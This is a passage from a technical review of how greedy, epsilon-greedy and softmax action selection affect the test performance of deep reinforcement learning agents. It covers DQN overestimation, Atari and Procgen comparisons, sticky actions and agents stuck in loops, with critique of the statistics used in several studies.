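Overestimation is easier to check than δ because the Q-values can be compared with the rewards the agent gets in play. The researchers pause training and let the agent play almost greedily. For each action, they record the network's Q-value and, after the episode ends, the discounted reward that followed. If the network predicted 1.2 and the discounted rewards added up to 0.9, the overestimate is 0.3. The published figure is the average over all actions taken.

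Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, did this for 125,000 steps after every 250,000 steps of training. They limited each reward to between −1 and 1 in the calculation, as in training. They also used ε = 0.001 instead of pure greedy selection, noting that some randomness usually helps because a greedy agent can get stuck. In Breakout, the player must press "fire" to launch a new ball after losing a life, so an agent whose greedy action is anything else will wait indefinitely.

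This measure differs from the value error in earlier sections because it compares a prediction with the greedy policy's return, which may be far below Q*. In the earlier two-state example, an error of about 0.02 sent the agent back and forth forever. The network predicted a value of about 1 and the agent earned 0, so the overestimate by this measure would be about 1, fifty times the error that caused the loop. A large overestimate can therefore result from bad choices as well as cause them.

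The average also mixes positive and negative errors. It covers only the actions the agent took, so it doesn't show whether a rejected action was better.

### From double DQN to Deep Double Q-learning

Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) reported the first large measurements in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*. They found that DQN overestimated action values in all 49 Atari games tested, by widely varying amounts. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, the estimates grew very large, and scores fell as they rose. In Pong, DQN played optimally despite a slight overestimate, which is possible when the errors do not change the ranking of actions.

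Their remedy, double DQN, changes only the learning target, using the network's delayed copy as the separate evaluator. Its value estimates were much closer to the returns achieved. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester 100%, the median over the 49 games rose from 93.5% to 114.7%. In Asterix the score rose from 70% to 180%. Both agents used ε = 0.05 at test time, so the improvement came from better values rather than a change in action selection.

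In a second test, which started episodes from positions that a human player had reached, the median was 47.5% for DQN and 88.4% for double DQN. A tuned double DQN, tested with ε = 0.001, reached 116.7%. Van Hasselt and colleagues had also lowered ε during training, refreshed the delayed copy less often and changed the output layer, so this result does not show how much the greedier test rule contributed.

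Double DQN did not eliminate overestimation. Nagarajan and colleagues measured it again on 57 games, with five runs per game, and found it in every game except Montezuma's Revenge, where their agents earned no reward. The delayed copy is an earlier version of the same network, so the two share many errors and are likely to overestimate the same actions.

Nagarajan and colleagues' algorithm, Deep Double Q-learning, trains two Q-functions on different batches, and each supplies the values for the other's targets. It overestimated less than double DQN in 42 of the 57 games and performed better in 47. They also varied how much of the network the two Q-functions share. The last column of the table gives the gain over double DQN in the average of the middle half of human-normalised scores.

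| What the two Q-functions share | Estimates | Gain over double DQN |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All hidden layers (the standard version) | Usually too high | 31% |
| Only the image-processing layers | Lower, and often too low | 32% |
| Nothing | Lowest, and often too low | 23% |

Reducing overestimation did not reliably improve play. On a subset of 11 games, giving each Q-function its own store of experience reduced overestimation further but slightly lowered the scores of the standard version and badly hurt the version with two separate networks. Each Q-function then had less varied data to learn from, which may have hurt performance more than the lower bias helped. Nagarajan and colleagues conclude that overestimation can be helpful or harmful, depending on the situation.

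The new algorithm also chooses actions differently, acting almost greedily on the average of its two Q-functions, whereas double DQN has only one. If the two Q-functions' errors were independent and equally large, averaging would reduce the typical error by 29%. The errors are surely correlated in a shared network, so the reduction would be smaller, but some of the improvement in play could come from this averaging rather than from less biased training.

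### Do the errors of successive networks cancel?

Davey, Shilova and colleagues (2025), in *StaQ*, take averaging much further. Their algorithm stores the last M Q-functions it has learned, q_k, q_{k−1} and so on, and combines them into

q̄_k = (1−β)/(1−β^M) · Σ_{i=0}^{M−1} β^i q_{k−i},

a weighted average in which β, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly older Q-functions lose influence. The policy is a softmax over q̄_k at temperature τ. This form follows from a penalty on moving away from the previous policy, together with a bonus for randomness.

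Averaging Q-functions can correct a wrong ranking of actions, which changing the temperature cannot do. Suppose the right action's value is 0.02 lower than the wrong action's in three of five stored Q-functions and 0.05 higher in the other two. Its equally weighted average is then 0.008 higher, so a greedy agent would choose it. Softmax selection from one of the three mistaken Q-functions would still favour the wrong action.

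The benefit of averaging depends on the errors differing between networks. Davey and colleagues doubted they would differ enough, because each network usually starts from the previous one's weights and trains on overlapping data. They tested this on small control tasks, such as swinging up a pendulum, where software can calculate the exact Q-function. At each iteration they trained a network for 5,000 gradient steps and computed its error for every state and action. They compared the newest network's largest error with the largest error after averaging the errors of the last M networks. Over 50 runs, the largest averaged error fell below the newest network's largest error as the iterations went on.

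Their settings correspond to β = 0.97. With a long memory, independent errors of equal size would shrink to about 12% of their original size. If every pair of errors had a correlation of 0.5, they would shrink only to about 71%. An error that all the networks share, such as too high a value for an action missing from the data, would not shrink. Averaging also has drawbacks, because old Q-functions describe old policies and a β close to 1 slows learning.

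Davey and colleagues could not compute exact errors on MinAtar, so they compared scores. Over 20 runs per game, aggregate performance rose almost steadily with M, the number of Q-functions kept, and performance at M = 300 was practically indistinguishable from performance with every Q-function kept. At M = 1, where the policy is a softmax over only the newest Q-function, performance sometimes collapsed. The temperature was the same for every M, so a higher temperature cannot explain the gain. But M also affected which data the agent collected, so the scores do not show how averaging would affect a network that has already finished training.

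Storing 300 Q-functions instead of one lengthened a Space Invaders run on a graphics processor only slightly, from 9.6 to 10.5 hours. Davey and colleagues warn that memory use and the time needed to choose each action may become significant with the larger networks used for full Atari games.

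## Controlled comparisons: one trained network, several action rules

The most direct way to compare action rules is to freeze a trained network and have it play the same game under each rule. The weights don't change, so any reliable difference in score comes from the rule. Few studies have run this test on Q-values. Two recent studies ran it on policy networks, which output action probabilities instead of estimates of reward.

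### Fast games in which slips are fatal

Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya (2017), in *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning*, compared softmax, greedy and ε-greedy selection on their best trained network in each of two Atari games. They had trained the networks with SARSA and softmax selection, lowering the temperature from 0.5 to about 0.005, and they kept the final temperature for the comparison.

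| Rule | Asterix score | Exploratory moves per game | Asteroids score | Exploratory moves per game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax, τ ≈ 0.005 | 104,299 | 47.6 | 15,833 | 31.3 |
| Greedy | 102,890 | 0 | 15,091 | 0 |
| ε = 0.001 | 98,264 | 3.6 | 11,105 | 2.1 |
| ε = 0.01 | 66,113 | 30.0 | 3,536 | 11.7 |
| ε = 0.05 | 7,152 | 56.8 | 1,521 | 47.3 |

Softmax scored 1.4% higher than greedy selection in Asterix and 4.9% higher in Asteroids. With one network per game and no measure of spread, those differences could easily be due to chance. The harm from uniformly random moves is much clearer. In Asterix, 48 softmax deviations from the greedy action per game did not lower the score, while 30 uniformly random moves lowered it by more than a third. In Asteroids, two random moves per game lowered the score by a quarter. One button in that game sends the ship into hyperspace, and the ship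 may reappear on top of an asteroid.

Softmax's departures from the greedy action lose little return because they happen almost only when the Q-values are nearly equal. With two actions at this temperature, the agent takes the lower-rated one about 12% of the time if it is rated 0.01 lower, and about 0.004% of the time if it is rated 0.05 lower.

For the same reason, the rule can't correct a large error. In sample games, the average difference between the Q-values and the discounted rewards that followed was more than 1, which is over 200 times the temperature. Part of that difference is luck, and part probably affects all actions equally. But if the network wrongly valued one action just 0.1 above a better one, the agent would choose the better one only about once in 600 million visits to that state.

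The third task was a hard version of Tetris with only S- and Z-shaped pieces. The network rated board positions instead of actions, and the softmax chose among the positions the agent could reach. Greedy selection cleared an average of 332 rows, and softmax cleared 326. At ε = 0.001, the average fell to 260, although the agent made a random move in only about half of its games.

A more recent Q-network also scores much lower when a small share of its actions are random. In *Beyond The Rainbow*, Clark, Towers and colleagues (2024) tested an improved descendant of DQN on Phoenix, an Atari game in which the player narrowly dodges many projectiles. Over three training runs, the final networks averaged 330,000 points with greedy selection, 194,000 at ε = 0.01 and 94,000 at ε = 0.03. Greedy selection also scored highest, and ε = 0.03 lowest, for each of five versions of the agent with one component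 removed.

Their measurements show that the gap between the two highest Q-values is a poor guide to how much random moves lower the score. Removing Munchausen, a change to the learning target, shrank the average gap from 0.282 to 0.055, but setting ε to 0.01 lowered the reduced agent's score by 62%, compared with 41% for the full agent. A uniformly random move usually isn't the second-best action, so the values of the worse actions matter too. The test did not include softmax selection, although the full agent's learning target assumes a softmax policy.

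### A greedy agent stuck in a corner

In Asterix and Phoenix, enemies keep moving, so the situation changes even if the agent repeats itself. *Reinforcement Learning with Dual-Observation for General Video Game Playing* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) tested DQN agents in games where an agent can come to a complete stop. The three small tile-based games came from a competition in which agents must play levels they have not seen. Each game has two training levels, which a designer altered or combined to make three test levels.

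Hu and colleagues trained four DQNs per game, for a million steps each. The networks differed in their input, which was either raw pixels or a code for each tile, with or without an extra close-up of the area around the player. At test time, each network played 20 runs per level with greedy selection and 20 with a softmax scaled by the range of Q-values in the current state:

π(a|s) ∝ exp( σ Q(s,a) / (Q_max − Q_min) ), with σ = 3.

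The best action is therefore always e³ (about 20) times as likely as the worst. This still leaves a lot of randomness, since an agent with five actions and evenly spaced Q-values would take the best one only 54% of the time.

In GoldDigger, the player collects jewels and avoids or kills monsters. The table gives average scores for the network with tile codes and the close-up, and for an agent that moves uniformly at random.

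| GoldDigger level | Greedy | Scaled softmax | Random moves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (training) | 129.1 | 110.8 | 3.8 |
| 1 (training) | 41.3 | 53.4 | 9.4 |
| 2 (test) | −1.2 | 105.8 | 9.3 |
| 3 (test) | 27.9 | 59.4 | 7.6 |
| 4 (test) | 99.4 | 92.4 | 2.0 |

Level 2 is level 0 with a wall added in the middle row. The greedy agent got trapped in a corner, and none of its 20 runs scored above zero. With softmax selection, the agent escaped the corner and scored almost as well as on level 0, using the same network. The random agent scored only 9.3, so randomness alone doesn't explain the recovery, and the agent was still using what the network had learned once it left the corner.

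The other three networks also failed on level 2 with greedy selection. Softmax raised the scores of two of them to 84.2 and 95.6 but left the third, which used pixels without the close-up, at −0.2. That network also scored close to zero on the training levels, so it had learned little that softmax could recover.

On level 4, the averages were 99.4 and 92.4, but the spread differed greatly. Greedy scores ranged from 26 to 116, and softmax scores from −5 to 189. Greedy selection is the better choice there if the worst case matters most, and softmax if the goal is the highest possible score.

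TreasureKeeper gave the opposite result. The player must keep itself and some treasure chests away from monsters for 600 time steps, and a single collision loses the game. Greedy selection won 112 of 400 runs over all networks and levels, while softmax won 75. On the test levels alone, greedy won 65 of 240 and softmax won 43. Hu and colleagues suggest that random moves sometimes took the player into a monster. With σ = 3, the agent takes a lower-rated action at least 4.7% of the time, or 28 or more times in a winning game. The difference was small for the network in the table above, at 35 wins against 31 out of 100.

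WaterPuzzle is a maze with a key and a door, and nothing moves except the player. On one of the training levels, the network with tile codes but no close-up scored 0 in all 20 greedy runs, so it never reached the key. With softmax, it won all 20. A greedy agent can therefore get stuck on training levels as well as unfamiliar ones. During training, ε never fell below 0.1, so random moves would have kept freeing the agent.

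On the unseen mazes, softmax hardly helped. It won 2 of 240 runs, greedy selection won none, and the random agent won 3 of 60. Following the Q-values even loosely was probably worse than ignoring them, as the theory predicts when an escape needs several moves in a row with low Q-values.

Two features of the experiment limit how far these results generalise. First, each group of 20 runs apparently came from a single trained network, and in games where nothing but the agent moves, the 20 greedy runs are probably identical. Second, Hu and colleagues tried only one value of σ, so a less random softmax might have freed the agent from the corner in GoldDigger without losing so many TreasureKeeper games.

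### Eleven rules for policy networks

Jang, Yang and Choi (2025), in *Stochastic Policies, Deterministic Minds*, trained 40 agents, five for each of eight Atari games, and tested each with eleven action rules for 100 episodes per rule. The agents used PPO, so the temperatures apply to a policy network's logits instead of Q-values. The table gives average scores for greedy selection and the four lower temperatures.

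| Game | Greedy | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breakout | 153.8 | 198.0 | 242.0 | 205.2 | 95.9 |
| KungFuMaster | 22,803 | 31,318 | 19,290 | 13,740 | 8,113 |
| Alien | 1,008 | 984 | 1,106 | 1,056 | 733 |
| Enduro | 775 | 787 | 780 | 678 | 407 |
| Freeway | 21.4 | 21.4 | 21.4 | 22.0 | 20.3 |
| Boxing | 98.2 | 98.1 | 98.0 | 96.6 | 90.8 |
| Pong | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 20.8 | 14.6 |
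| Qbert | 3,894 | 3,778 | 3,440 | 2,405 | 844 |

At a temperature of 10, which makes action selection nearly uniform, scores collapsed in every game. The other five rules either dropped the lowest one or two logits before sampling or converted logits to probabilities with a linear function instead of an exponential one.

Jang and colleagues conclude that a policy with low or moderate randomness did best in five of the eight games. The temperatures in the table don't transfer to a DQN. Greedy selection modifies a PPO agent's trained policy, which samples at temperature 1, whereas a DQN's learning target already assumes greedy choices, so sampling is the modification. The results still show what happens when an agent no longer always takes its top-ranked action.

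### Best of ten against one

Greedy selection finished behind the best of ten alternative rules in five of the eight games. The optimizer's curse applies to this choice among rules as it does to a choice among projects. Even if all eleven rules were equally good, greedy selection would come first in only one game in eleven on average, so finishing behind the best alternative in five games is weak evidence against it.

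The result reverses when the temperature is fixed in advance. At 0.1, softmax beats greedy selection in three games (Breakout, KungFuMaster and Enduro) and loses in five. At 0.5 and at 1.0, it also wins three and loses five, though the winning games differ. At 2.0, it loses all eight. Judged by the number of games won, none of the temperatures Jang and colleagues tested would be a better default than greedy selection across these games.

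Some of the individual wins are also too small to distinguish from chance. In Enduro, the lead at temperature 0.1 is 12 points, while the standard deviation of scores across episodes is about 190. Even if all 500 episodes per rule were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 12 points.

The experiment accidentally tested greedy selection twice in Freeway. The game has three actions, so a rule that drops the two lowest logits always picks the top one, just as greedy selection does. That rule scored 22.03 and greedy selection scored 21.41, a difference that randomness in the choice of action can't explain. The best rule in Freeway scored 22.06, so almost all of its lead over greedy selection also appears between two identical rules.

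In Breakout, the gain from random selection is also much larger than the difference between two measurements of the same policy. One of the straight-line rules gives zero probability to every action but the top one in that game, which makes it the same as greedy selection. It scored 146.5 and greedy selection scored 153.8, a difference of about 7 points, while temperature 0.5 produced a gain of 88. The randomness also raised the lowest score from 6 to 22 and narrowed the spread relative to the average. Jang and colleagues suggest that greedy agents fall into repetitive patterns in Breakout. They did not record loops, but the explanation fits the failure to press "fire" that Nagarajan and colleagues describe.

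The score in KungFuMaster also rose substantially, by 37% at temperature 0.1, and the lowest score more than doubled, from 3,400 to 7,000. But the gain occurs only in a narrow range of temperatures. The score is below the greedy score at 0.5, and 40% below it at 1.0.

### What a negative error after an unlikely action means

Jang and colleagues also try to explain why randomness hurts. A PPO agent has a second network that estimates V(s), the expected return from state s under its policy. After each step, they computed the one-step error

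δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

and averaged it over the steps on which the agent took an action that the rule itself considered unlikely. The average was often negative, reaching −10.7 in KungFuMaster at temperature 2.0. They read this as proof that the value network is too optimistic about rarely tried actions because it has overfitted to common ones.

But a perfect value network would give negative errors too. If V is exactly right for the policy π, the average error after action a in state s is

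E[δ | s,a] = Q^π(s,a) − V^π(s),

the action's advantage. A trained policy gives low probability to actions that are worse than its average, so their advantages are mostly negative. Suppose the policy takes an action worth 1.00 with probability 95% and one worth 0.50 with probability 5%. Then V is 0.975, and the average error is +0.025 after the first action and −0.475 after the second, although the value network has made no mistake.

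The measured errors are therefore consistent with overfitting but don't show it. They mainly confirm that unlikely actions are worse, which is enough to explain why scores fall at high temperatures. The errors also weren't always negative, averaging +2.3 in KungFuMaster and +2.5 in Qbert at temperature 0.1. A test for optimism would compare V(s) with the returns the training policy achieves from s, in states that are rare in training.

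Their finding that randomness makes scores less stable also depends on the measure. They used the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean), which rose from 0.00 to 2.90 in Pong. The 2.90 comes from a straight-line rule whose mean score was only 2.8, and dividing by such a small mean makes the spread look very large. At temperature 2.0, the coefficient is 0.38. At temperature 10, it is negative because the mean score is negative.

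### Greedy play below chance

*What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) compares scores with that of a uniformly random agent on the same levels, a reference point that Jang and colleagues did not use. The test used 48 PPO networks, six for each of eight games from Procgen, a benchmark that generates game levels automatically. Each network trained on 200 levels, then played 100 others, both by sampling from its policy and by taking the most probable action. The table shows the five games where the two rules clearly differed and one where they did not.

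| Game | Random moves | Sampled | Greedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 |
| FruitBot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 |
| BossFight | 0.09 | 1.36 | 2.28 |
| StarPilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 |

In Miner, all six networks scored well above chance when they sampled actions and below chance when they chose greedily. In Heist, sampling beat greedy selection by 2.43 points but did no better than random play. Completing a Heist level scores 10 and failing scores 0, so the average scores imply that the sampled policy completed 29% of the new levels, the random agent 32%, and the greedy policy 5%.

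Greedy selection also did worse than sampling on the levels the networks had trained on, so unfamiliar levels were not the only cause of the gap. In Miner, the networks scored 7.48 on their training levels when sampling and 1.21 when greedy. After a longer training run in Heist, networks completed 69% of their training levels by sampling and 36% by greedy selection, barely more than the random agent's 35%.

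Keshari considers two explanations. One is that greedy selection turns a slight, arbitrary preference into a fixed choice, so the agent repeats a failing path. The other is that many of Procgen's 15 actions have identical effects, which can split the probability of one move across several actions. If three buttons move the player left with a probability of 20% each, and "up" has 25%, greedy selection goes up even though the total probability of going left is 60%.

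To distinguish between the two explanations, Keshari added up the probabilities of equivalent actions and picked the group with the highest total. The scores fell slightly further, to 0.47 in Miner and 0.08 in Heist, which makes the second explanation less likely. The result doesn't prove the first, because nobody counted repeated states and some actions are equivalent only in certain situations.

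With Q-values, duplicate buttons cause a different problem. Three buttons with the same effect should have equal Q-values, so they don't affect greedy selection, but softmax selection gives the move three times the weight it would have with one button. If "left" and "up" are equally good, and three buttons move left but only one moves up, a softmax agent goes left 75% of the time at any temperature.

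These PPO agents were also weak. Most trained for 8 million steps, and their policies were still spread over many actions. Greedy selection fell below chance only in games where the policy was highly random. In StarPilot, where the policy was most concentrated, the two rules scored about the same. The games differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't show that concentration is the cause.

### Which games favour which rule

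Randomness helped most in games where an agent can stand still or retrace its steps with little harm, as in GoldDigger's corner, WaterPuzzle's training maze, Miner and Heist. Breakout also belongs here if its greedy agents fail by not launching the ball. In these games, a greedy agent repeats its wrong choice, while a random move wastes at most a little time.

Greedy selection did better in games where one bad move can end the game or can't be undone. These included TreasureKeeper, Pong and Qbert, as well as Phoenix and Asteroids when the alternative used uniformly random moves. Forced movement probably matters too. In FruitBot the screen keeps scrolling, so the agent can't stay in one place and has little need for a way out of loops. KungFuMaster is full of enemies, but a small amount of randomness still helped, so it doesn't fit neatly into either group.

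This sorting was done after the results were known, so it is a hypothesis. The comparisons also mix Q-values with policy probabilities, and strong networks with weak ones. In the *RLDX-1 Technical Report* (2026), choosing among sampled actions helped an early policy but hurt later, better-trained ones, which suggests that the stage of training matters in robotics too.

The form of the randomness may matter more than whether there is any. In Asterix and Asteroids, softmax at a very low temperature did not measurably lower scores, while a few uniformly random moves lowered them substantially. High temperatures were ruinous in Qbert, but a temperature of 0.1 reduced the PPO agents' scores by only 3%. In the games tested so far, a low temperature does fairly little harm as a precaution against loops, but it can free an agent only when the network prefers the wrong action by a small margin.

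### How to run a fair comparison

A fair test uses one set of levels or random seeds to choose the temperature and another to measure its score. Jang and colleagues advise practitioners to tune on held-out seeds, but their count of winning games uses the same episodes to pick the best rule and to score it. With ten equally good rules and independent standard errors of 10 points, this reuse inflates the winner's score by about 15 points. For Q-values, the temperature should also be reported relative to a typical action gap.

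The sample size is the number of trained networks, not the number of episodes. Each network provides one difference, its softmax score minus its greedy score on the same levels and starting positions. The results to report are the average difference and how much it varies between networks. A thousand episodes from one network can show that softmax helps that network, but not that it generally helps networks trained the same way. The comparison still needs many episodes. Greedy scores in Jang and colleagues' Breakout test had a standard deviation of about 148, so an 80% chance of detecting a 10% improvement would require roughly 1,450 independent episodes per rule.

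Keshari's protocol is a good model for other comparisons. It fixes the random draws that select the levels, averages each network's results over three draws before any statistical test, and corrects for testing eight games at once. Without a correction, eight independent tests at the 5% level have a 34% chance of producing at least one false positive. The choice of draw had a large effect in Keshari's comparison of two network designs on Heist, where the p-value ranged from 0.028 to 0.27.

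Comparing greedy and softmax selection requires three additional runs. A uniformly random agent shows whether a gain reflects any skill, and a second greedy run with new seeds shows how much two measurements of the same policy can differ. An ε-greedy rule that makes as many non-greedy moves as the softmax rule shows whether weighting those moves by Q-value helps. Elfwing and colleagues came close to this last comparison by counting exploratory moves.

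In a controlled comparison of action rules, no other part of the agent should benefit from more varied actions. *Learning from Trials and Errors* (2026) reports that a robot-control agent built on a language model succeeded 52.6% of the time at temperature 0 and 60.0% at 1.25, with success dropping sharply at temperatures of 1.75 and above. But a second model compared several sampled actions before the agent took one. At temperature 0 the samples would all be the same, so the second model would have nothing to choose between. The gain therefore can't be credited to random action selection alone.

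Average scores can hide the effect of a temperature setting, because loops and fatal mistakes both produce a cluster of very low scores. A report should give the standard deviation, the average of the worst tenth of episodes, and the number of episodes that ended in death or ran out of time. Counting how often the agent returns to a state and makes the same choice would test the loop explanation directly. The report should also state the time limit, because a longer limit gives a softmax agent more time to escape from a loop but, in a dangerous game, also more chances to make a fatal move.

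## Reports from benchmarks, game programs and planners

Controlled comparisons of action rules are rare, but many researchers testing something else have had agents get stuck, and some recorded their fixes. In Atari research, these fixes gradually became testing conventions.

### How a little randomness became standard in Atari tests

Most Atari research uses the Arcade Learning Environment, which runs the original console games in an emulator. Before deep networks became standard, *A Comparison of Learning Algorithms on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Defazio and Graepel, 2014) tested agents whose Q-values were weighted sums of screen features. Each agent trained for 5,000 episodes and then played 500 test episodes. SARSA still made some random moves during the test, whereas Q-learning played greedily, so the comparison between them reflects both the learning algorithm and the test rule.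 In several combinations of game and algorithm, the agent repeatedly reached the episode limit with zero reward.

Defazio and Graepel also varied the amount of randomness for SARSA in Seaquest, a submarine game. The usual ε of 0.05 worked well, but values below 0.02 worked poorly. Softmax worked only at temperatures between about 0.8 and 2, and no temperature they tried matched the best ε. They called softmax unworkable in practice because its temperature needed tuning for each game and each agent. They used the same setting in training and testing, so the results do not show which of the two it affected. The results suggest why Atari researchers settled on ε, which needs no adjustment for the size of a game's rewards.

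Mnih and colleagues also tested their agents at ε = 0.05 in their larger 2015 DQN study. At the emulator's usual 15 decisions per second, that means a random move every 1.3 seconds on average. Soon afterward, Van Hasselt and colleagues tested their tuned double DQN at 0.001, or one random move every 67 seconds.

Researchers sometimes compared agents that had different test settings. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015), which introduced a way to choose which stored experiences to train on, tested ordinary DQN at ε = 0.05 and its own version of DQN at 0.01. Part of any difference between their scores could come from the less random test. This effect can be large. In the Asterix comparison by Elfwing and colleagues, one network scored nine times as much at 0.01 as at 0.05. The tuned double DQN agents in *Prioritized Experience Replay* all used 0.001, so that comparison was fairer.

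By 2020, a test ε of 0.001 was well established. *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration* (2020) used it to test versions of Rainbow, an agent that combines several improvements to DQN, on 57 games. A version that trained without ε-greedy selection did not use it in the tests either.

### What a deterministic emulator allowed

The original Atari console had no source of random numbers. In the emulator, a game always starts in the same state, and the same sequence of actions always has the same result. A program can therefore get a high score by memorising one good sequence and replaying it.

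Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, used a program called the Brute to show how well replaying memorized actions works in a deterministic game. The Brute stores the histories it has tried as a tree and follows the best one so far, occasionally taking a random action to search for a better one. It needs to try each branch only once, because a second try would give the same result.

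Sticky actions make the emulator slightly unpredictable by sometimes repeating the agent's previous action instead of executing its new one, usually with a probability of 0.25. The table gives average scores with and without sticky actions after 50 million frames of training.

| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
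| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

In an early test, the Brute beat the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games. In a later test under a different protocol, it scored about twice as much as DQN in Asterix and Space Invaders when there were no sticky actions. Adding sticky actions sharply lowered its scores in all five games tested but hardly affected DQN's.

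Sticky actions are a mild disturbance. On each frame until the agent's new action takes effect, the emulator may repeat the previous action instead. With a repeat probability of 0.25, the new action starts on time 75% of the time and one frame late another 19%, and the average delay is a third of a frame. If the agent makes a decision every four frames, only 0.4% of its decisions are ignored entirely. A player that responds to the screen can correct for such delays, but the Brute cannot, because a slightly different history leads to a part of its tree that it has never explored.

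Older ways of varying the test changed only the start of the game. In a random no-op start, the agent does nothing for a random number of steps, often up to 30. Everything after that is still deterministic, so with a limit of 30 a purely greedy agent can play at most 31 different games, even over 100 episodes. Machado and colleagues note that no-op starts have no effect in Freeway and that methods like the Brute still do well with them. Starting from positions in a human player's game has a similar weakness. It also makes scores hard to compare, because a game of Pong that starts from a late position cannot yield the 21 points possible in a full game.

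Replacing some of every agent's actions with uniformly random ones would also prevent agents from relying on memorisation, but it would interfere more with good play. In Q\*bert, a single random action can make the player jump off the edge of the pyramid and lose a life. With sticky actions, an agent approaching the edge can choose to do nothing before it lands, and the emulator will probably have stopped repeating the jump by then.

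### Randomness that tests an agent and randomness that rescues it

Random moves at test time serve two purposes, which researchers often do not distinguish. *Autonomous Penetration Testing using Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives both in one sentence. Its agents, trained to attack simulated computer networks, were tested at ε = 0.05 to keep them from getting stuck in a state forever and to keep their policies from overfitting the scenario.

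A test ε both checks for memorisation and helps an agent escape from loops. The score therefore combines the harm from random mistakes with the benefit of escaping loops, and the two effects can't be separated from that score alone. Randomness that tests for memorisation should be part of the task and the same for every agent, while designers should be free to choose how much randomness their agent uses to escape loops. Sticky actions solve part of this problem by moving the test's randomness into the emulator, so researchers can compare greedy, ε-greedy and softmax selection under the same conditions.

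The common sources of randomness differ in whether they can help an agent that keeps choosing one useless action.

| Source of randomness | What it changes | Can it free the agent? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No-op start | The first moments of the game | No |
| Human start | The starting position | No |
| Sticky actions | When a new action takes effect | No |
| ε-greedy or softmax selection | Which action the agent chooses | Yes, eventually |

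Machado and colleagues state that ε-greedy policies tend to do better than greedy ones on Atari games. They cite the first benchmark on the emulator and the 2015 DQN study, but present no comparison of their own. Clark and colleagues more recently found that stronger networks lost 41% of their score in Phoenix when ε rose from 0 to 0.01. The results may differ because weak agents gain more from escaping loops than they lose through random mistakes, while strong agents gain less and lose more. Nobody has tested this explanation across many games.

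### The fire button in Breakout

Sticky actions cannot replace randomness in the agent's choices, as the earlier Breakout example from Nagarajan and colleagues also shows. In that example, the agent never presses "fire" after losing a life. If it moves left at every step, the emulator can only repeat "left", so the ball never appears.

Their own tests combined sticky actions with ε = 0.001, which may be slow to free a stuck agent. If only one of the game's 18 actions launches the ball, a random launch takes 18,000 decisions on average, or 20 minutes of play in an episode that lasts at most 30. If all nine actions that include the fire button work, the average wait is about two minutes. At ε = 0.05, the two waits would be 24 seconds and 3 seconds. An ε low enough to avoid most random mistakes may therefore be too low to free a stuck agent before the episode ends.

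An agent that stalls keeps the points it has already earned, so a table of results does not show whether a game stopped after the first life or the agent played badly to the end.

Nagarajan and colleagues counted how often test episodes reached the 30-minute limit, over more than 1,000 training runs with 200 rounds of testing each, but they do not report how often their agents failed to launch the ball. In 37 of the 57 games, no episode reached the limit, and in four others only one or two did. Complete stalls of 30 minutes must therefore have been very rare in most games at ε = 0.001. These counts exclude shorter stalls and loops that ended when an enemy killed the player. They may include episodes without a loop, since a skilled player can survive for 30 minutes.

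Some researchers have changed the time limit instead of the action rule. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) recommends letting games run almost without limit but ending an episode after five minutes without a reward. One reason was an emulator bug that can freeze BattleZone so that more than 20 hours of random actions neither earn a reward nor end the game. The five-minute rule saves computing time but does not free a stuck agent. In the Breakout example with one launching action and ε = 0.001, the agent would have only a 22% chance of launching the ball before the rule ended the episode.

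### An empty house in Sungka

Dionido and Bautista (2019) observed the same failure in a small study of Sungka, a Filipino board game. Each player has seven pits, called houses, and a store for captured stones. On each turn, a player picks up the stones from one house and drops them one by one around the board. In *Mastering the Game of Sungka from Random Play*, they trained a DQN for 10,000 games against a random opponent and at first tested it with ε = 0. When the network had not trained enough, it got stuck choosing a house with no stones in it.

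Choosing an empty house leaves the board unchanged, so this was probably the same kind of loop as bumping into a wall in the grid. Dionido and Bautista switched to a very small ε and reported their main results at ε = 0.01. At that setting, if three of the seven houses contain stones, a stuck agent needs about 233 attempts on average to make a legal move. They could also have prevented the problem by limiting the argmax to houses with stones, without adding random moves elsewhere. They give no scores for ε = 0, so it is unclear how many games the problem affected or whether the fully trained agent still had it.

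Their results also show that a nearly deterministic test can have very little variety. Against an opponent that always plays the fullest house, the agent won 99.5% of 1,000 games when it moved first and none when it moved second. If the agent makes 20 moves per game, about 82% of games at ε = 0.01 contain no random move. These are probably all identical, so the 1,000 games provide much less evidence than 1,000 different games would.

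### When every move wins

Greedy selection can go wrong even in a very strong chess agent. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took positions from ten million online games and used Stockfish, a leading chess program, to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict these estimates. For each move, the network assigns probabilities to 128 equal ranges, or bins, of win percentage. The program then plays the move with the highest expected win percentage, without searching through possible continuations. This is in effect greedy selection from a learned Q-function in which winning is the only goal and a later win counts as much as an early one.

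The largest model reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level, but it sometimes failed to finish games it was clearly winning. When Stockfish finds a forced checkmate, it reports the number of moves needed, but Ruoss and colleagues converted all such reports to a win percentage of 100%. The network therefore learned the same value for a mate in three and a mate in five. In other very strong positions, several moves can also fall into the top bin. The greedy choice among them then depends on tiny differences unrelated to which move wins sooner.

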